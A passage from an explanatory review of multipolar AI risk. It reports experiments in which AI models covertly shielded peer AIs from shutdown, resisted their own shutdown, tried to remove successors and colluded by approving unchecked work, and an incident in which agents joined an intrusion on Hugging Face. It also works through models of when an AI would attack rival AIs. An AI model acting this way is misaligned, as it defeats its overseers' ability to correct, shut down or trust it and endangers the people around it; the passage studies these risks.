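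Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks and regulators that adapt, but it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who walks in front. For the same reason, he thinks that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not change the outcome, and that people may have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

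The story doesn't fully explain why competition would drive out companies that serve people. A company whose AI did exactly what its shareholders wanted could automate just as thoroughly and trade just as fast. It might still fall behind if it spent its profits on them. Suppose two companies start at the same size and both earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a quarter of its earnings to humans and so grows by 15 percent a year. After 50 years, the first is about eight times as large. Patient shareholders could avoid this by postponing their spending. In Critch's version, however, training for productivity has given the companies' AIs goals that nobody understands, so misalignment causes part of what he attributes to competition.

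*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if every AI did what its operator asked. Its premise is that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did this work better, a company or government that insisted on using humans would lose to one that didn't. Governments funded by oil already tend to depend less on their citizens, and governments funded by taxes from AI companies might too.

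Culture could change in the same way. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but one that AIs could spread and maintain wouldn't need healthy human followers to survive.

Attempts to fix one part of this could weaken another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. They might stay rich but lose their influence, or AI-run businesses might eventually outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

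*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects this view to individual users. Taking an AI's advice doesn't necessarily disempower people, but it can if the advice distorts their view of reality or replaces their own values. If people who rely on AI in this way outperform those who work without it, competition could spread the habit through much of the economy.

Only Christiano's second account involves a deliberate takeover, and even there each AI may be acting for itself. In the others, people may agree to every step without wanting the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. Reliably preventing scheming would therefore leave much of this danger in place.

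Dependence on AI isn't enough either to count as a lasting loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also requires that people have permanently lost every realistic way to restore their influence. A country that ran its hospitals with AI but could replace the AI within a few years, at some expense, wouldn't meet this condition.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would give up their influence without resisting. He objects that accounts of a gradual loss include the feedback that makes it worse but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as protest and regulation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood writers have already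 gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. People might also act before the technology arrives, because they expect it to transform society.

Jedlička expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States, and China's government has more control over companies. Some paths may still lead to disempowerment, but he considers backlash, new restrictions or open conflict more plausible than a smooth decline.

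He is probably right that people would resist, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Nineteenth-century machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest, so protest is most likely to work while police forces and armies still consist of people. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up. If Europe restricted AI and its rivals didn't, Europe could become poorer and weaker, and so come under pressure to lift the restrictions. To succeed, a backlash would have to reduce competition between countries as well as within them.

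### Harm from war between AIs

Open conflict could be worse for humans than a gradual decline. In one of Critch's stories, two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and see only what the faulty system reports. This is a catastrophe but not a takeover, because neither AI seeks or gains power.

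More armed powers would mean more systems that could fail. Suppose each country's system has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of starting such a war by mistake, independently of the others. Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 10 percent with two countries and 36 percent with nine, the number that have nuclear weapons today. Human doubt has prevented such mistakes, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. An automatic system would remove that safeguard unless the AI was at least as good at recognizing false warnings.

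Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would encourage countries to automate such decisions, because faster weapons leave less time to think. The Soviet Union built a partly automated missile-launch system, the "dead hand", and a country that is falling behind might want something similar. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. But AI might also make war less likely by giving leaders better information and helping monitor arms-control agreements.

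A slow war would give people more time to make peace, but it could still be deadly. Critch imagines a world war in which both sides reluctantly build more and more robots to kill the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

If misaligned AIs fought one another, they would probably attack power stations, factories and ports that people also need. An AI might target people directly if its enemy still relied on them to run factories. Better defences for each AI wouldn't necessarily protect the people around it.

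Peace between the AIs might not save humans either. In a faster version of Critch's production web, three networks of factories spread across the Earth by building more factories. To avoid a conflict, they divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. The factories keep expanding until they have used up what humans need to live.

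## Whether the first powerful AI could disable its rivals in time

A single AI can win outright only if it stops the others before they can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use simple arithmetic, in what they call the lag-attack-defence model, to estimate how likely it is that only one AI will be left. The inputs are hard to determine. By late 2026, people had reasonable measurements of only one of them, the lag, and only for released AI models.

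### A race between an attack and a defence

The model has two AIs that both want power. The leader knows it is ahead and starts planning an attack on the follower as soon as it can. An attack means any action that would permanently disempower an undefended rival. The follower starts building its defence as soon as it can, and a finished defence stops every attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" in a narrower sense than usual. For them it starts when an AI comes into existence and ends when the AI is acting freely on its own goals and is able to carry out an attack or a defence. That could happen well before superintelligence. The model uses four lengths of time:

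- T is the takeoff time, which is the same for both AIs.
- L is the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- A is the time an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- D is the time an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at time T + A, and the follower finishes its defence at time L + T + D. The leader wins if:

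T + A < L + T + D

The takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

A < L + D

Suppose the lag is 60 days and a defence takes 30. The first AI then has 90 days to complete its attack, so an attack that takes 80 days succeeds but one that takes 100 does not. This holds whether each takeoff lasts a week or a decade.

Bostrom thought the course of the takeoff mattered, because a late burst of speed widens the leader's advantage in ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the size of this advantage is irrelevant in their model, because the result depends only on who finishes first.

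Speed still matters indirectly, as another of their examples shows. An attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader just wins (100 is less than 50 + 51). If both AIs have fewer resources, the attack might take 150 days and the defence 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the leader now loses (150 is more than 75 + 51). The leader wins if the attack time minus the defence time is less than the lag (A − D < L). If AI became ten times faster at both, the attack would take 10 days and the defence 5, and a lag of six days would be enough for the leader to win. Faster AI therefore helps the leader unless the lag shrinks too.

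The takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If a careful developer spends an extra month making its AI safe, that month has the same effect as a longer lag, while a follower that finishes its takeoff a month faster by copying the leader effectively shortens the lag.

### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows the true values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. One is to rank the three times from longest to shortest, without estimating their lengths. In four of the six possible orders, either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, so the two together do as well, and the leader wins. In the other two, the attack takes longest and the result depends on the exact numbers. For example, with a lag of 8 days and a defence of 5, an attack that takes 10 days succeeds but one that takes 20 doesn't.

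They imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence about half as long as the attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 1% | Yes |
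| Attack | Lag | Defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The four orders in which one AI is certain to win have a combined probability of 92 percent, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. But in orders that account for 91 of those 92 points, the lag between AIs is longer than the attack. The result therefore comes mostly from the assumption that the AIs are months apart and attacks take days.

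The other way is to give each time an average and a spread. Suppose all three times follow normal distributions (bell curves). The lag (L) averages 15 days with a standard deviation of 3, the attack (A) averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence (D) averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins if L + D − A is above zero. This total has an average of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. A win requires a total nearly three standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about 0.003. If the lag instead averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the probability is almost 1.

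The figure of 0.003 assumes very precise knowledge of the lag and the attack. If their standard deviations were 10 days instead of 3, the same averages would give the leader about a 20 percent chance. Nobody can predict to within ten days, let alone three, when an AI will be able to attack its rivals. Anyone who gets a probability close to 0 or 1 from this model has probably been too confident about the inputs.

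### When the leader would choose to attack

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. In a more realistic one, it attacks only if that is worth the risk:

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Here p is the leader's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the leader values winning at 100 and failing at 0. If leaving the follower alone is worth 50, the leader attacks whenever p is above 50 percent. If leaving the follower alone is worth 95, it holds back even when p is 92 percent. But if failing is no worse than leaving the follower alone, it attacks whenever p is above zero.

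Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest designing AIs that gain little from total victory, for example because they care much less about the distant future than about the present. They also suggest making a failed attack more harmful to the attacker. An AI that depends on trade with its rivals, for instance, would lose that trade if its attack failed. They consider such measures more practical than trying to change the lag or the attack time directly. The follower will almost always defend itself, because an attack is fatal to an undefended AI, while defence only uses up resources.

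The follower could also attack, but it would have to finish before the leader had a defence, which requires L + A < D. The leader could also defend itself instead of attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think neither possibility changes much, since a leader that attacks and fails ends up roughly as well off as one that defended successfully. This is doubtful in a world that still has police, armies and developers who can turn an AI off, because they might shut down or destroy the leader after a failed attack.

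### Not knowing who is ahead

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs uninformed about their rivals' abilities, because an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to be cautious. This is roughly the opposite of today's practice of publishing rankings.

Their argument works only when a defence has a good chance of being ready in time. Suppose an AI values being the only survivor at 100, sharing the world with its rival at 50, and its own destruction at 0. Its rival will attack if ahead and defend if behind, and a failed attack leaves both in place. Let p be the chance that the AI is ahead, and q the chance that the leader's attack is fast enough to beat the follower's defence. Then:

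value of attacking = p × [100q + 50(1 − q)]

value of defending = 50p + 50(1 − p)(1 − q)

An AI that is behind gets nothing if it attacks, because its rival strikes first and finds it undefended. If it defends, it survives only if the rival's attack is too slow. With these values, attacking is better than defending whenever p + q is more than 1.

If an AI is 92 percent sure that attacks beat defences, it should attack even if it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that it is ahead. If it is behind, its defence will probably come too late, so it loses little by attacking. If it thinks attacks have only a 30 percent chance of beating defences, it should attack only when it is more than 70 percent sure that it is ahead. Uncertainty about who leads therefore deters attacks mainly where defence is already strong.

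### Many rivals

To end up alone, the leader has to beat every rival, and each has its own lag and defence time. The leader also has to divide its resources between several attacks, which slows each one. If it had a 92 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be 43 percent.

In practice the results would not be independent. Rival AIs may run on the same kinds of chips and operating systems, and a single flaw could expose all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend variety among AIs, though they admit that this variety could make it harder to align one AI with a method developed for another.

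The number of rivals also matters less than how close the nearest ones are. Suppose three rivals are 1, 6 and 12 months behind the leader, an attack takes 3 months and a defence takes 1. The nearest rival is ready after 2 months and survives. The other two would need 7 and 13 months, so the attack disables them first. The result is still multipolar, but with two powerful AIs instead of four.

A crowded field tends to shorten the lag between the leader and the rest, because more projects fill the gaps. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still hesitate to recommend having more projects, because people would then be less likely to agree not to build dangerous AI at all and would have more systems to watch.

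### What the model leaves out

In the model, an attack either destroys a rival for good or has no effect, regardless of how strong either side is. Economists who study war often make the chance of winning depend on strength instead. In one common version, the attacker's chance is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. A leader that is three months ahead then has a 54 percent chance of winning if strength doubles every year. If strength doubles every month, the leader is eight times as strong as its rival and its chance is 89 percent. Under this assumption, a fast takeoff helps the leader, as Bostrom said. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their result about takeoff would not hold in this case.

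The model also has only one round. A defence that stops this month's leader may not stop next month's, and a failed attack warns everyone else. A rival that loses some of its computers might restore itself from a copy. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) covers this last kind of recovery. It describes a defender that divides its spending between finding its own weaknesses and responding faster to break-ins. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all its extra spending into the response. This reduces the expected time that its systems spend compromised from 0.79 to 0.30, and its total costs from 6.57 to 4.10, in that model's units. The strategy helps only if a defender can sometimes recover from a successful attack.

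The lag-attack-defence model also leaves out bargaining, although two AIs that could trust each other to keep an agreement would both avoid the losses of a fight.

An AI that had eliminated every other AI would not yet have taken over, because it would still face governments and armies. But it would have removed the AI systems those armies might have relied on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict with humanity would be more like a conventional war, and they advise against using their model for it.

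### How far apart the developers are

The lag is the only one of the three times that anyone measures regularly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's best model a score of 65, the highest of any model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, up from its predecessor's 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

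The order changes quickly. On 27 October 2026, the best Google model in the index had 50 points, eight fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Google had a model one point above Opus 5.5. The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. An AI would need particular skills to disable its rivals, and the company with the best overall score might not have the best attacker.

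Points are hard to convert into time, but several people have tried it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first did as well. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These numbers grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

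Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report also puts China's open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

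Kimi's distance from the leading model depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader. Four days later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests and based most of the index on private material. Kimi then scored 46, twelve points behind the leader, though neither model had changed. The gap may have widened because developers prepare their models for well-known tests. If so, the longer estimates are better guides to a conflict, which would be full of unfamiliar problems.

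The strongest open-weight model is Chinese and the leading models are American, so the same figures roughly measure how far China lags behind the United States. The lag is about three or four months on the usual tests, and perhaps much longer on private ones. China may find it hard to keep the lag that short, because once AI does most of the research, a country's computing capacity determines how many AI systems it can put to work on it. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

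All these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Release dates can therefore reverse the order. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a follower finishes an equally good one in March and releases it in April. The follower would appear to be a month ahead when it is really two months behind. The lag in the model also starts when the AI first exists, and a misaligned AI inside a company might begin planning long before customers could use it.

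### Whether the same lag is worth more than before

A three-month lag gives the leader a greater advantage if AI is improving faster, and Raschka's figures offer slight evidence that progress is speeding up. By early June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 points on his scale, which is Ergo's current score. By early September, Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's 337, and by December, Fable 5.2 had 368. The score therefore rose by about 14 points in the first three months and 31 in the next three. But the older models may have scored somewhat higher than the levels given here, so the real increases could be more even.

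The companies disagree about whether AI is already speeding up their research. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The second figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and neither figure measures speed. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go about 35 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger if AI also made the remaining work faster or ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

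Google DeepMind reported in the same month that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Forecasters at AI Futures Project also shifted toward faster progress that month, and now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

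These reports might all be accurate, because the companies may be at different stages. That would be the most worrying explanation for anyone concerned about a single winner. If AI speeds up every company's research equally, the follower can stay three months behind, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars, even though the gap in ability widens as Cotra fears. If AI speeds up only the leader's research, the time lag grows too. On the evidence so far, AI probably speeds up some research, but no public data show that one company is gaining much more from it than the others.

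### Whether better AI helps attackers or defenders

Nobody has measured how long a superhuman AI would need for an attack or a defence. The closest substitute is research on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use it to argue that attacks will probably be faster. They reason that in cybersecurity, a defender has to find nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed.

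The research they rely on is less favourable to attackers than this suggests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. Suppose a piece of software has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them at random and the defender finds and fixes d, also at random. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to know about that the defender has not fixed is:

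a × (N − d) ÷ N

For software with ten flaws, this gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many (at most ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two rarely find the same ones, but the defender benefits later, because few flaws are left. Once the defender has found them all, even a far stronger attacker has none to exploit, so a leader's advantage in ability would not help it with this kind of attack.

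Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Real software changes constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. They also assumed the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for fast attacks therefore applies to the upper part of the table, but superhuman AI might belong in the lower part.

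The same pattern appears in land wars. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an invader can concentrate its forces at a weak point. France's Maginot Line failed in 1940 because it didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both sides' resources would probably have helped France more than Germany. The pattern holds only if a full defence of any one point stops an attack there and the defender has enough resources to fully defend every point.

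Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, then on average two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and two hundred when each side fires a thousand. The defender can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones might be different, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn. But Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it far from certain that defending drones could fill the space around a target.

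Biology may favour attackers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI might struggle to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. It adds that once AI can't improve any further in a field, a lead gives little protection, and the outcome depends on whether the field favours attack or defence. A follower might therefore be able to do great harm to the leader, or to everyone, without being able to win.

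There is therefore no single balance between attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that even for cyberattacks alone, people use the term for quite different things, including how often attacks happen, how much damage they do and how difficult they are. It considers asking how to help defenders more useful than asking which side is favoured.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is much easier, because they can keep the peace while spending little on arms. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then requires a great many weapons. If attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. Between AIs,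 however, such a war could be the worst result of all for humans if it left one misaligned AI without rivals.

### Fixing flaws before an attack

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. AI may shorten the early steps much more than the installation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report which found that AI can turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. In such cases, attackers learn where the flaw is from the fix itself. The remedy is to deliver fixes faster, which depends on companies and users as well as on AI.

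Some defenders will also be much slower than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts firms that pay for the most advanced protection with organisations that adopt it late. It notes that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. Cheap AI labour could remove that limit. The leading AI developers are probably better protected than most targets, but they depend on power companies, chip suppliers and contractors that may not be as well protected.

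However, breaking into a rival AI's computers may not disable the rival for good. Its developers could disconnect the machines, restore a clean copy and start again. To make the damage permanent, the attacker might have to destroy data centres, which requires weapons, or get the people in charge to shut the rival down, which requires influence. Both would probably take longer than a break-in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their idea of an attack that completely destroys an AI comes from cybersecurity, but most cyberattacks do not completely destroy their targets. Their formula uses the time a permanent attack would take, so an estimate based on break-ins is likely to be too short.

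If the follower is 93 days behind, an attack that takes a month succeeds however quickly the follower could build a defence, because the attack is over before the follower's AI is ready to begin. If the attack takes two years and the defence takes one, the defence is ready nine months before the attack is finished. Current lags are therefore short enough to protect followers from a slow, physical attack, but not from a fast one that does permanent damage.

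A follower's best hope against a fast attack is a defence that doesn't have to wait for its own most powerful AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that engineers find and fix weaknesses in advance, but in their formula this can only reduce D, which doesn't help when the lag alone is longer than the attack. In reality, people using older AI could finish the work before either takeoff ended, so the defence would be ready however long the lag was. Garfinkel and Dafoe's table gives some reason to think this could work for software, because if a weaker AI had already found every flaw, a stronger one would have nothing to exploit. The table gives no similar reason for missiles or engineered diseases.

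## Whether AI systems side with one another and fail together

People can prepare defences before a dangerous AI arrives only if the AIs helping them will work honestly against other AIs. Drexler's competing critics and the aligned informer in the AI Futures Project's scenario both depend on this. Such an arrangement can fail if the AI doing the checking sides with the AI it checks, or if it misses that AI's mistakes because it makes the same ones. These are separate problems, since two AIs can make all the same mistakes and still be rivals.

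### Protecting another AI from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether AI models would protect another AI from shutdown when nobody had told them to. They used eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional AI company and had a routine job, such as grading another agent's work or managing the server that stored the other agent. If the model did the job properly, the other agent would be lost. In one scenario, the model had to grade the other agent's work from A to C based on a year's financial data. The data showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which meant the other agent would be shut down.

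The model knew the other agent, which the researchers call its peer, only from records of their past work together. These records were the main thing the researchers varied. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another team, reports trust scores of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one.

All eight models protected their peers at least some of the time, and they did so more often when the peer had been cooperative. Uncooperative peers still got some protection. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented a cooperative peer's shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials in one scenario, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer from deletion in up to 97 percent of trials in another. These rates are extremes among many combinations of model, scenario and peer, so they are a poor guide to a typical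 case.

Unlike most of the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Refusing openly is much less dangerous than secretly protecting a peer, because people can see the refusal and give the job to someone else.

The models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro did so in an average of 31 percent of trials with a peer and 1 percent without one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* examined this effect in four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model made shutdown decisions about itself, with and without a peer in the story, and about a peer. Adding the peer raised GPT-4o's rate of protecting itself from 1 to 43 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 percent. Yang sorts the four models into those that overrode the shutdown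 instruction, those that openly refused it and those that fully complied.

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford got a more moderate result when they asked agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. According to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), the agents tried to prevent their partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases. One agent said the shutdown would be comparable to murder if it meant losing data tied to the partner's memory or identity.

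### What might explain it

The models could do all of this without caring about one another, and Potter and colleagues don't claim that they care. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Yujin Potter explains that "peer-preservation" names the outcome and does not imply a motive. The same article quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who wasn't surprised by the results, because the models learned from human writing and humans tend to protect one another. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) adds that a model trained to avoid causing harm might apply the rule too broadly and treat the deletion of a working AI as harm.

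The replication tested whether the models protect only other AIs in this way. It kept the history of the relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. This is good evidence against the idea that the models were siding with other machines. The test doesn't show whom they would support in a conflict between an AI and a human, because it never made them choose.

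A general tendency to avoid deleting things also wouldn't easily explain the effect of the trust score, since it would apply to cooperative and uncooperative peers alike. Together, the results look most like an imitation of how people treat colleagues, although the replication didn't identify a mechanism and Potter's team doesn't know of one either.

Other critics think the models may have recognised that the situation was artificial and played along. The fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, and a model that had read that scenario might have taken the name as a cue for a story about rebellious machines. The company also kept a file rating the trust between two programs out of ten, which real companies seldom do.

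A common criticism of shutdown experiments, that their prompts stress how important it is to achieve the goal, doesn't apply here. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that models in earlier tests had tried to preserve themselves largely because of such wording, and that the risk fell almost to zero when the researchers removed it. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. The team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer. This makes it less likely that the laboratory software caused the behaviour, but the researchers still invented the story about the peer.

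The exact percentages are not very reliable. The replication covered five of the eight models and mostly found the same pattern, with better peers getting more protection. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got results that differed from the published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective.

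### When helping has a price

The models in these experiments gave up almost nothing by protecting a peer. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a wider range of situations, including some in which helping another AI interfered with the model's own work. They put five models from five developers into seven settings and measured how often each acted as if another model's welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 helped less when it had to give up more to do so.

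Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated members of their own model family better than other models. If more capable AIs had the same preference, copies of one model would be more likely to act together, but these groups would have less reason to trust one another. A world of rival developers would then be somewhat safer from collusion than the peer-preservation results alone suggest. The other three models showed no such preference, so it would be unwise to count on this effect.

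An AI may also turn against another AI that would replace it. *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways* describes a test in which models learned that their developer planned to shut them down the next day and use a successor. With an extra nudge in the instructions, every model except GPT-4o acted to avoid this, in some cases by trying to get rid of the successor. This resembles the prediction that AIs with incompatible goals will treat each new AI as a threat. However, DeepMind found that such behaviour depends heavily on how the instructions describe the goal, which weakens this evidence.

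In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what keeps two AIs cooperating against their instructions once they have started. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, but were rewarded for accepting it anyway. Many pairs began to approve work that neither had checked. Cahyono saved their histories at that point, then changed one condition at a time, using GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

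Telling the agents that the reward had stopped didn't reliably end the collusion, and a penalty had no significant effect. When one of the two agents was replaced and there was no reward, the newcomer never approved unchecked work, although its partner sometimes still did. With the reward, collusion formed again, even if the newcomer was a different model. Simpler pricing programs, which learn by trial and error to keep prices high together, stop colluding when a new rival arrives. The language models, however, kept the habit in their memory. Erasing that memory ended the collusion in every case, as Drexler's conditions would predict, but a partial memory was often enough to sustain it.

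These agents seem to have colluded because it was the only way to finish the job, not out of loyalty to each other. Once Cahyono fixed the fault that had made honest checking impossible, they immediately rejected bad work as reliably as agents with no history of collusion. The results still suggest that AIs from different developers can collude easily when they have an incentive to, and that removing the incentive may come too late.

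Agents can also agree without being rewarded for it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a thousand agents chose between two meaningless options and tended to settle on the same one. Agreeing on how to divide the gains of a takeover would be harder because the agents would want different splits, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to attend the same concert but each prefers a different one.

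The largest known case of cooperation among AIs happened outside a planned experiment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves during a test, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion to two OpenAI models, and mainly to one of them. The agents were therefore mostly copies of one model working on similar tasks, so the case is much weaker evidence about whether rival AI systems would cooperate than about whether copies would.

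### How often different models make the same mistake

An AI might approve another AI's bad work without favouring it, because both are wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions, looking only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models would pick the same wrong answer only as often as expected by chance.

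| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

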